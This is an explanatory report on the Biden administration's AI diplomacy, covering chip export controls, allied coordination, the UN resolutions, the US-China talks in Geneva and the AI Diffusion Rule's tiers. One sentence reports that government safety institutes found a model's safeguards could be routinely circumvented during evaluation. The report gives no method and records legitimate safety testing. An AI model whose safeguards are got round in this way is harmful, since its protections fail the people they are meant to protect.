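# The Biden administration's AI diplomacy: building coalitions with allies and talking to China

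## 2021 to 2023: chip controls, a safety institute and an agreement to talk

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of American diplomacy in its own right under Joe Biden, who was president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025. His administration restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China and pressed allies to do the same. It also founded a government body to test AI models, led a resolution on AI through the United Nations and opened talks on AI with the Chinese government. In its last days, it set different levels of access to advanced chips for different countries. Some of these measures drew friendly countries together and excluded China, while others brought American and Chinese officials into direct talks.

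In this report, a bloc is a group of states that admits members by political alignment and gives them access or influence that it denies to outsiders. A declaration that any government may sign, and that gives its signatories no advantage, does not create a bloc, even if few sign it. A channel is a recurring, agreed way for two governments to talk about a subject, so neither a single meeting nor a promise to meet is enough. The term "Western" is loose, since Japan matters as much here as any European country.

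### The strategy towards China

The administration summed up its China policy as "invest, align, compete", meaning it would invest in American industry and research, align with allies, and compete with China from that position. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) that draws on interviews with thirty-three former Biden officials, Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia write that the officials took China's rise as permanent and thought a war would be catastrophic. They wanted a steady rivalry rather than outright victory, with enough diplomacy to keep the rivalry from turning into conflict. Biden told China's president, Xi Jinping, much the same in Bali in November 2022. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), he promised vigorous competition alongside allies and asked for open lines of communication.

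For two years the Biden administration had very little communication with China. A 2021 meeting in Anchorage, Alaska, broke down into public accusations, and the pandemic prevented most others. Chinese officials rejected the word "competition" and tended to treat meetings as rewards for good American behaviour. Relations worsened after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023. The administration was partly responsible for the lack of contact. Sarah Beran, a senior White House official for China, told Carnegie that it had spent its first two years on allies and on strength at home. Chivvis and Hsia also blame Biden's talk of a global contest between democracies and autocracies.

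The United States and China resumed regular contact through Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. They met in Vienna in May 2023, in Malta in September and in Washington in October. This channel was for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

### How an export control works

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods that have both civilian and military uses. It can require a licence for particular products, uses or customers, and it puts restricted customers on a blacklist called the Entity List. If BIS adds a "presumption of denial", the licence requirement amounts to a ban.

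Chips are hard to control under such a system because many of them never enter the United States. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is Californian, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. When the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports, as The Wire China recounts in its 2025 history of the controls. BIS responded in 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American machines and design software counts as a direct product of American technology, so American licensing rules apply to it wherever it goes. The 2020 version covered any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and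 China* (2025).

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration applied this tool to all of China. The new rules cut the country off from the best AI chips, the software for designing its own, the machines for manufacturing them, and the components for building those machines. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identified these as four chokepoints. The ban covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The threshold for connection speed was meant to cover chips built to work together by the thousand in data centres, but not those in video game consoles.

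The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set thresholds for factories by type of chip. The rules covered logic chips, which do the computing, if they were made with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants making chips this advanced faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge those for foreign-owned plants in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants, even if no American goods were supplied.

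BIS gave military reasons for the controls, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous systems, and it also cited surveillance. The ban covered sales to civilian companies too because a narrower approach had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but CSIS notes that the centres kept building machines with the same processors, which they bought through shell companies.

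### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

Companies outside the United States also made essential chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is another large equipment supplier. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together account for nearly 90 percent of world sales of chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. If the Dutch and Japanese kept selling, China could replace much of what the Americans withheld.

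Western countries coordinate many export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its members add items by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains that a new item can take three years to add and that the founding document rules out measures against any particular state. The Biden administration therefore negotiated directly with the two governments, and when that produced no quick agreement, it went ahead without them. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called the American rules "a down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs itself.

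Japan and the Netherlands partly followed the American chip controls. In January 2023 Sullivan received his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to impose controls of their own. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. The Dutch issued their regulation in June, using a clause of EU law that lets member states act alone on public security grounds. Neither country adopted anything like the foreign direct product rule or a China-wide ban on advanced chips. Both also resisted Washington over which tools and companies to cover and whether their engineers could keep servicing machines already in China.

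The arrangement comes close to a bloc. Political alignment determined which countries took part, and taking part mainly meant losing sales. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that his government could accept the loss but "cannot accept conflict with the United States". A person familiar with the later negotiations recalled that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was ready to threaten allies who did too little. A clearer benefit came only in December 2024, when BIS again extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

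### Broad or narrow controls

Biden's officials disagreed about how broad the chip controls should be, which delayed the first rules by most of a year. According to the Carnegie account, a plan was ready in late 2021. The technology staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, wanted broad restrictions. They believed that AI capability grows exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would lead to a large gap later. Several of them had developed such proposals at think tanks before joining the government.

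The Treasury, under Janet Yellen, thought China would catch up anyway. Its officials argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology would give Washington something to bargain with, while controls would push Beijing into building an industry of its own. Supporters of the controls replied that Xi was already trying to do without American suppliers, so continued sales would only help China's military advance faster. Biden sided with the White House staff, though former officials told The Wire China that he asked for a "scalpel" on export controls while telling his team to "go for the jugular" in the wider technological contest. Sullivan described the resulting policy as "small yard, high fence," meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies.

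The restrictions widened over time. In September 2022 Sullivan had already dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China in favour of "as large of a lead as possible". The first chip controls also had a loophole. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its banned A100 chip, slowed the connection between chips to below the limit, and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

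Officials spent months arguing over how to fix the rule. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell something roughly equivalent to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on computing power alone, measured as total processing performance. This score is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, which stopped companies from selling the same computing power split across smaller chips. BIS extended the controls to the overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China, and required licences for exports to dozens more countries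 from which chips might be sent on to China.

The year's delay left the H800, another of Nvidia's modified chips, legal until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train its R1 model, whose release in January 2025 shook American stock markets. This is some evidence that the broad camp was right about where to draw the line, but it does not settle the Treasury's larger worry that the controls would shelter a growing Chinese industry.

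### November 2023: Bletchley, the safety institute and Woodside

Two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They were among 28 countries that endorsed it, along with the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories agreed to identify risks of common concern and build up shared scientific evidence about them, but the declaration did not commit them to any specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

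In the same days, Washington announced a body that could do such work, the US AI Safety Institute. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Its job was to evaluate advanced models for dangerous capabilities, develop tests and benchmarks, and write guidance for companies and regulators. It could not demand access to a model, stop a release or fine a company, so it depended on developers' consent. Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but it gave the institute no power to enforce that duty. Congress had not passed a law creating the institute, so a later administration could reshape it at will.

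It made sense to announce the American institute on a diplomatic trip, because Britain was founding its own that week and the American mandate included sharing information and research with foreign counterparts. Two governments with testing bodies can compare methods and agree on what a good test looks like. If enough governments agree, companies everywhere will prepare for their test. This is the kind of influence described in the definition of a bloc, so the choice of partners was political. The institutes' network, which first met a year later, did not include China.

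The American declaration on military AI was a looser arrangement. First published in February 2023, it sets out non-binding measures for governments: reviewing military AI systems for legality, testing them, training the people who use them and keeping the ability to switch them off. The Washington Times (2023) reported that by 13 November forty-five countries were working with the United States on these measures and that China had not joined. The supporters were disproportionately countries friendly to the United States, but they gained no privileges over those that stayed away, so the group does not meet the test for a bloc.

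On 15 November Biden and Xi met at a country estate in Woodside, California. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement on government talks. The American text emphasizes risk and safety, while the Chinese one lists AI alongside science and technology as a field for cooperation and includes Xi's complaint that export controls deprive the Chinese people of their "right to development". Neither readout gives a date for the talks, an agenda or the rank of the participants. The two governments first acted on the agreement in Geneva the following May. Raimondo had already set up a working-level dialogue on export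 controls during her visit to China in August.

Critics immediately objected that China would not keep its word. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, accused the Chinese government of lying and, in The Washington Times, urged Biden to warn Xi against using AI to interfere in the 2024 American elections. When a reporter asked Biden, in connection with the fentanyl trade, whether he trusted Xi, he replied "Trust but verify" and added that blunt talk with competitors prevents misunderstanding, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). This is a weak answer about AI, because nothing agreed on AI at Woodside could be verified. Beran gave Carnegie a better answer, that regular meetings were meant to create predictability, "something to stand in for trust". If so, distrust is a reason to hold talks, and the critics'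 objection matters only once someone proposes a deal.

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who wanted a law to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, said that nothing Xi told Biden that day was "binding on the next two presidents", a problem that "trust but verify" does not address.

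## 2024: two UN resolutions and the first government talks with China

Six months passed between the agreement at Woodside to talk about AI and the first meeting. In the meantime, American and Chinese diplomats were already arguing about AI in New York, where the United States was negotiating what became the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. (Some accounts give 11 March, which is the date of the draft.)

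### The American resolution

In *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly asked governments to help developing countries benefit from AI through funding, training, better digital infrastructure and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also asked them to make AI safe at home by encouraging developers to test systems for weaknesses before release and give users a way to report failures. Its other domestic requests were to support labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, protect personal data, and work against discrimination by automated systems.

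The firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, but does not name any. Most of the other requests are softer. The long list of safety measures, for example, only "encourages" states to act "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities and circumstances".

No state has to do any of this, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no international body, according to a legal note from the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, told reporters that the members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern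 us", which overstated the effect of a text with no means of enforcement.

The resolution also leaves out military AI by defining AI systems as only those "in the non-military domain". This let the negotiators avoid an argument about weapons that other UN talks had failed to settle in a decade. The United States was separately seeking support for its own declaration on military AI, which fifty-four countries had backed by October 2024.

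American diplomats began working on this non-binding text in December 2023. A senior official told AP (2024) that they spent 42 hours in group negotiations and hundreds more in talks with individual countries. They took suggestions from about 120 governments. They made this effort partly because of a complaint, reported in Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024), that earlier agreements on AI had left out developing nations. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) also cited Biden's wish to restore American leadership at the UN.

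According to Axios' *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote*, developing countries secured language in the resolution on the threat to jobs and on the basic infrastructure, such as electricity and broadband, without which access to AI means little. The resolution calls for research into the effects on labour markets and for support for workers who lose out. Its wording on infrastructure is vaguer, referring to "digital infrastructure connectivity".

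American officials also accepted most of the edits that China, Russia and Cuba proposed, after what one of them called "lots of heated conversations". This helps to explain the consensus, and suggests that countries had to commit to little to join it. Beijing evidently saw no conflict between a resolution on human rights and its own AI rules. Data Center Knowledge noted that China was bringing in rules requiring AI chatbots to "adhere to the core socialist values".

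China joined the sponsors late. It was not among the 55 countries that sponsored the draft of 11 March, or among those behind the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published three days later. Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* reported that by 20 March, the day before adoption, China was one of about 97 sponsors. Thomas-Greenfield had worked on this since December. Axios thought China's support guaranteed a large majority, but the official who spoke to AP said that all member states had already reached consensus the week before, so China's sponsorship added only the symbolism of the two rivals backing the same text.

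The UN General Assembly's final list has 123 sponsors for the resolution. Russia, Cuba and Iran are not on it, though none of them forced a vote. Adoption by consensus suggests only that no government objected strongly enough to vote against the resolution in public, although AP took it to mean that all 193 members supported it.

### China's resolution

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution on AI, this time proposed by China, and again without a vote. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to build and use AI. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) begins by reaffirming the American resolution, and much of the rest could have appeared in that resolution. Like the American text, it excludes military AI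 and provides for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so governments and companies remain free to refuse.

The two resolutions differ mostly in emphasis. China's text has more on training, joint laboratories and cooperation among developing countries, and much less on testing AI systems before release. It says that human rights must be respected but, unlike the American text, does not call for an end to the use of systems that violate them. It also requires the secretary-general to report back on the difficulties developing countries face, while the American text gives the UN no definite task.

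Two passages appear to be aimed at Washington. One expresses concern, without naming any country, that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold back AI and global cooperation. The other calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Ten days before the resolution's adoption, the US Treasury had proposed new limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. On the day of adoption, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, used the second passage to attack American sanctions. *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports him saying that the sanctions do not fit the principle of an inclusive business environment and could divide the world's AI rules.

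But almost the same phrase was already in the American resolution, in a paragraph about the private sector that recognises a need for more collaboration to provide such an environment. The Chinese resolution instead calls directly on "the international community" to provide it. China may well have proposed the phrase as one of its edits to the March text, though the public accounts do not identify who proposed what. The United States endorsed the phrase twice while keeping its export controls, which indicates how little either resolution constrained it.

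China also got less on the UN's role than its diplomats suggested. Beijing wants the UN to lead on global rules for AI, and Fu said that the resolution highlighted the UN's central role. But the text supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a role it has had for decades. It says only that the UN system has "an important role to play" in AI capacity-building.

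The two resolutions had mostly different sponsors at first, but their final lists overlapped heavily. According to UN General Assembly records, the 28 first sponsors of China's resolution included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but no members of NATO or the G7, the group of rich democracies. Only four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were among the first sponsors of both resolutions. The United States and the rest of the G7 later joined China's resolution, as did Russia, which had not sponsored the American one, and the total passed 140. Just over a hundred countries sponsored both texts. India and the Philippines, which have territorial disputes with China, sponsored only the American one.

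Journalists interpreted the resolutions differently. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the second one "largely symbolic" and the latest round in a "tug of war" in which each power was trying to write the rules and make the other look like the source of trouble. An AP report, published by ABC News as *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, also described two rivals determined to shape the technology, but said they had been cooperating on these first steps. Fu's remarks at a single press conference supported both readings. He called the resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role, then demanded that it lift its sanctions.

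The sponsor lists are evidence against the view that the United States and China were recruiting rival camps. That would have put pressure on some countries to choose, but over a hundred backed both resolutions. The United States and China also signed on to each other's texts, each at the last minute. This fell short of cooperation, because they never drafted anything together and reached agreement by leaving out military AI and anything that affected access to chips. They were competing for credit with developing countries, and both could gain some.

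Any UN member could sponsor either resolution, and sponsorship brought no privileges, so neither group of sponsors was a bloc. Because the negotiations involved the whole UN membership and ended when the texts were finished, they did not amount to a channel between the US and Chinese governments.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The talks promised at Woodside took place between the two resolutions. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, and Wang Yi agreed to them in Beijing in April, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. American officials then tried to keep expectations low. They told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and were not looking for particular results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research. One official said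 that "our technology protection policies", which included the chip controls, were "not up for negotiation", but that it was still "worth opening a channel" on AI risk.

This left China with little to bargain for. The subject on which it most wanted movement was closed before its delegation arrived.

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

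Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that translated the Chinese account of the meeting, pointed out that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles China's negotiations on global AI rules, yet the ministry sent its America specialists to lead the delegation. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of US-China relations, with AI safety second, while Washington sent technology officials for a professional discussion. That is a reasonable inference from Yang's role, but it fits the rest of his delegation less well, because it included officials from the internet regulator and the industry ministry, which supervise Chinese AI companies and would hardly have been needed for a purely diplomatic exercise. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although American officials had said that military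 uses of AI would come up.

The governments issued separate accounts afterwards. The White House described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it in-depth, professional and constructive. Both said the two sides had explained how they approached the risks of AI. Each account also included a complaint that the other left out. The Americans said they had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese said they had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry, and repeated that the UN should take the lead in global governance. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, noted that the White House did not explain what sort of misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance and disinformation.

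The talks produced no joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) recorded no decisions or deliverables. Geopolitechs called the talks a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", partly as praise, given the state of US-China relations.

The newsletter describes several meetings between American and Chinese specialists in the preceding months, which its writer attended. They help explain why the officials would have struggled to get further. Each side doubted that the other would regulate. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, above all the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They worried that strict American rules would be pointless, or would hurt American companies, if China stayed lax. Most of the Chinese wanted to talk about export controls and their country's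 right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, since its companies had to watermark AI content, check the legality of their training data and undergo safety evaluations. The United States had voluntary promises from companies and an executive order that might not survive the next election, so doubts about whether its rules would last had some basis.

*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argued that the Geneva meeting mattered as a precedent, and warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. For a while a second round looked likely. Sullivan met Wang in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese press release indicated there would be another AI dialogue.

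No second meeting took place before Biden left office in January 2025. In 2026, after the two governments had agreed to start again, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* called the Geneva meeting the last dialogue before a two-year freeze. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise says that the two governments had "been here once before". The Biden administration never had a working channel with China on AI, though AI could be raised in the Sullivan–Wang channel, which covered the whole relationship.

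### Lima and nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. There they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Many later accounts overstate what the presidents said in Lima. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, says that they "jointly agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems". This sounds like a commitment, but the presidents only affirmed a need, which is a statement of shared opinion. It also extends the statement from the decision to fire to the whole nuclear weapons system, which includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that analyses their signals, the links that carry orders and the missiles themselves.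 Under the Lima statement, either country could use AI in all of these. A program could report an incoming strike, rank the possible responses and recommend one within seconds, and this would still be consistent with the statement, at least on paper, as long as a person then decided.

The best case for calling the Lima commitment a real guardrail starts with how hard Washington had tried to get it. The United States committed to human control in 2022. In the spring of 2024 the State Department publicly pressed China and Russia to do the same, but before Geneva a senior official would not say whether the subject would be a priority. In May, RSIS suggested that the two countries make it a joint priority, and said the rapid growth of China's nuclear arsenal made this more urgent. China had an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 and about 500 in January 2024, against 3,708 for the United States. By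 November, Xi himself had backed the principle. Officials on either side can now cite a public commitment at the highest level when a general or a contractor proposes more automation, and future negotiators can build on it. Sandia National Laboratories describes the outcomes of the US-China discussions on AI as modest and counts Lima as the most significant advance.

There is also a strong case that neither side gave anything up. Washington repeated a promise it had already made, and Beijing ended no known programme. Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war, and Xi presumably has more than most because he has concentrated so much authority in himself. Nobody can verify compliance either, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how much weight a commander gives to a computer's recommendation.

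On balance, the second case is right about 2024. Neither president gave up anything for the statement, and it probably changed nothing that either military was doing. It could still become a constraint later. If faster missiles or better AI make a human decision look dangerously slow, some officers will want to shorten or remove that step, and the Lima principle would then be an obstacle. It would apply only in the United States and China, because Russia, the other government the State Department had been pressing, had no part in the statement.

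## November 2024 to January 2025: the safety institutes' network and the tiers of chip access

On 20 November 2024, four days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the American institute as chair. Raimondo had launched the network in May at the Seoul summit, which followed the one at Bletchley. By the time the members met, Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) reported that he had vowed to repeal Biden's main AI policy.

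### What the network did

The members had already run a joint test, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, on its general academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a limited set of material. They found that small differences in method can affect the results, which governments need to know before they rely on each other's evaluations.

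The members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and impersonations. About a third was to come from USAID, the American aid agency.

None of this covered the most dangerous uses of AI, which the United States worked on alone or with one partner. That same week the American and British institutes shared early findings from their test of the biological and cyber capabilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. TIME reported that both institutes found the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Washington also set up a taskforce of federal agencies to test models for national security risks.

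The division of labour was probably sensible. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested that institutes might do best to share methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already exchange intelligence. They also thought the network was more a gathering than an entity, because it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions.

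### Who was missing

Without such a procedure, membership was negotiated, and Washington announced the result. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement in Seoul, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the member list Raimondo and Blinken confirmed in September included Kenya instead. Germany and Italy could take part only through the EU.

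China was the most obvious absentee, and Raimondo did not say outright why. In ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said officials were still working out which other scientists might come, and she named risks that every country should want to prevent, such as the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. But in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), she described the network as a way to coordinate with allies and like-minded partners. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was blunter, saying in a recorded message to the meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road".

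Adan and colleagues offered a more practical reason. Institutes learn how advanced models work and how to draw out their full abilities, and a rival could use that knowledge to build better models. As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggested letting Chinese universities or individual researchers join some of the network's working groups as associates or observers. China had not named an official safety institute, but this cannot explain its exclusion, because Australia, France and Kenya were members and had not yet founded institutes either.

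The network therefore chose its members partly on political grounds, and it gave them some influence over how the world tests AI. This made it a weak bloc, and Washington also wanted to use it to influence its own partners. CSIS pointed out that the EU's AI Office had until May 2025 to write codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models, almost all of them American companies. Belonging to the same network as that office gave the United States a chance to shape European rules before they applied to American firms.

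### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS tightened the chip controls again (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, along with more kinds of chipmaking equipment and software.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further and announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country, even Britain or Japan. The rule applied to chips at or above the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, and to some less powerful chips with a high performance density. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory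 to a Polish data centre also needed American permission.

BIS then made exceptions, which depended on the buyer's country. Commentators soon called the three groups of countries tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could get any number of chips without a licence, but had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The buyer's headquarters, and those of any parent company, also had to be in Tier 1, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify.

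Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing rules for them, so licence applications still faced a presumption of denial, as did those from companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.

Every other country was in Tier 2. BIS would presume in favour of licences for a Tier 2 country until the chips licensed to it from 2025 to 2027 reached a cap of 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further licences. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies then used to train large models, scores about 15,800 TPP, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. It was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could have no more than Luxembourg. BIS set the cap in computing power, so a country that bought newer chips with twice the H100's score would get only half as many.

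A government could raise its cap by up to 100 percent if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The full increase would bring the cap to 1.58 billion TPP, allowing another 50,000 H100s. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when BIS published it.

Small orders needed no licence, and BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's cap. A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under this exception. It was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, whose orders are far too small to train a leading model. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, to stop a large buyer from avoiding it by splitting its order among subsidiaries.

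### Approved data-centre operators

The cap mattered less than it seemed, because companies could legally avoid it by obtaining one of two kinds of operator approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to approved operators did not count towards a country's cap.

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply to become universal operators, which would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single authorisation. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and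 could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. A single company could therefore install more chips in a Tier 2 country than the country's own cap allowed.

Companies from Tier 2 could become national operators, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each operator's limit per country rose in steps from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each operator's cluster about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

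| Route for chips into a Tier 2 country | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country to the end of 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with the full increase for security assurances | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| National operator, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
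| National operator, per company per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion TPP | 320,000 |
| Universal operator, per company per country | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power | Depends on the company |

To be approved, operators, including data-centre companies in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, had to adopt much of American policy on China as well as meet requirements for physical security and cybersecurity. They had to stop depending on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies and follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American. They could have no ties to the Chinese military and had to report joint ventures with Chinese firms.

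### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled the export of some AI models for the first time. It required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Applications to send weights to recipients headquartered outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Tier 1 companies could store such weights in Tier 2 countries without a licence if the facility met strict security standards. BIS applied the same control to models trained abroad on chips under its jurisdiction.

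A Tier 2 country could reach the threshold with the chips its cap allowed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, 50,000 H100s working together would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations. BIS was evidently counting on the leading models to go well beyond the threshold, and it noted that developers planned clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

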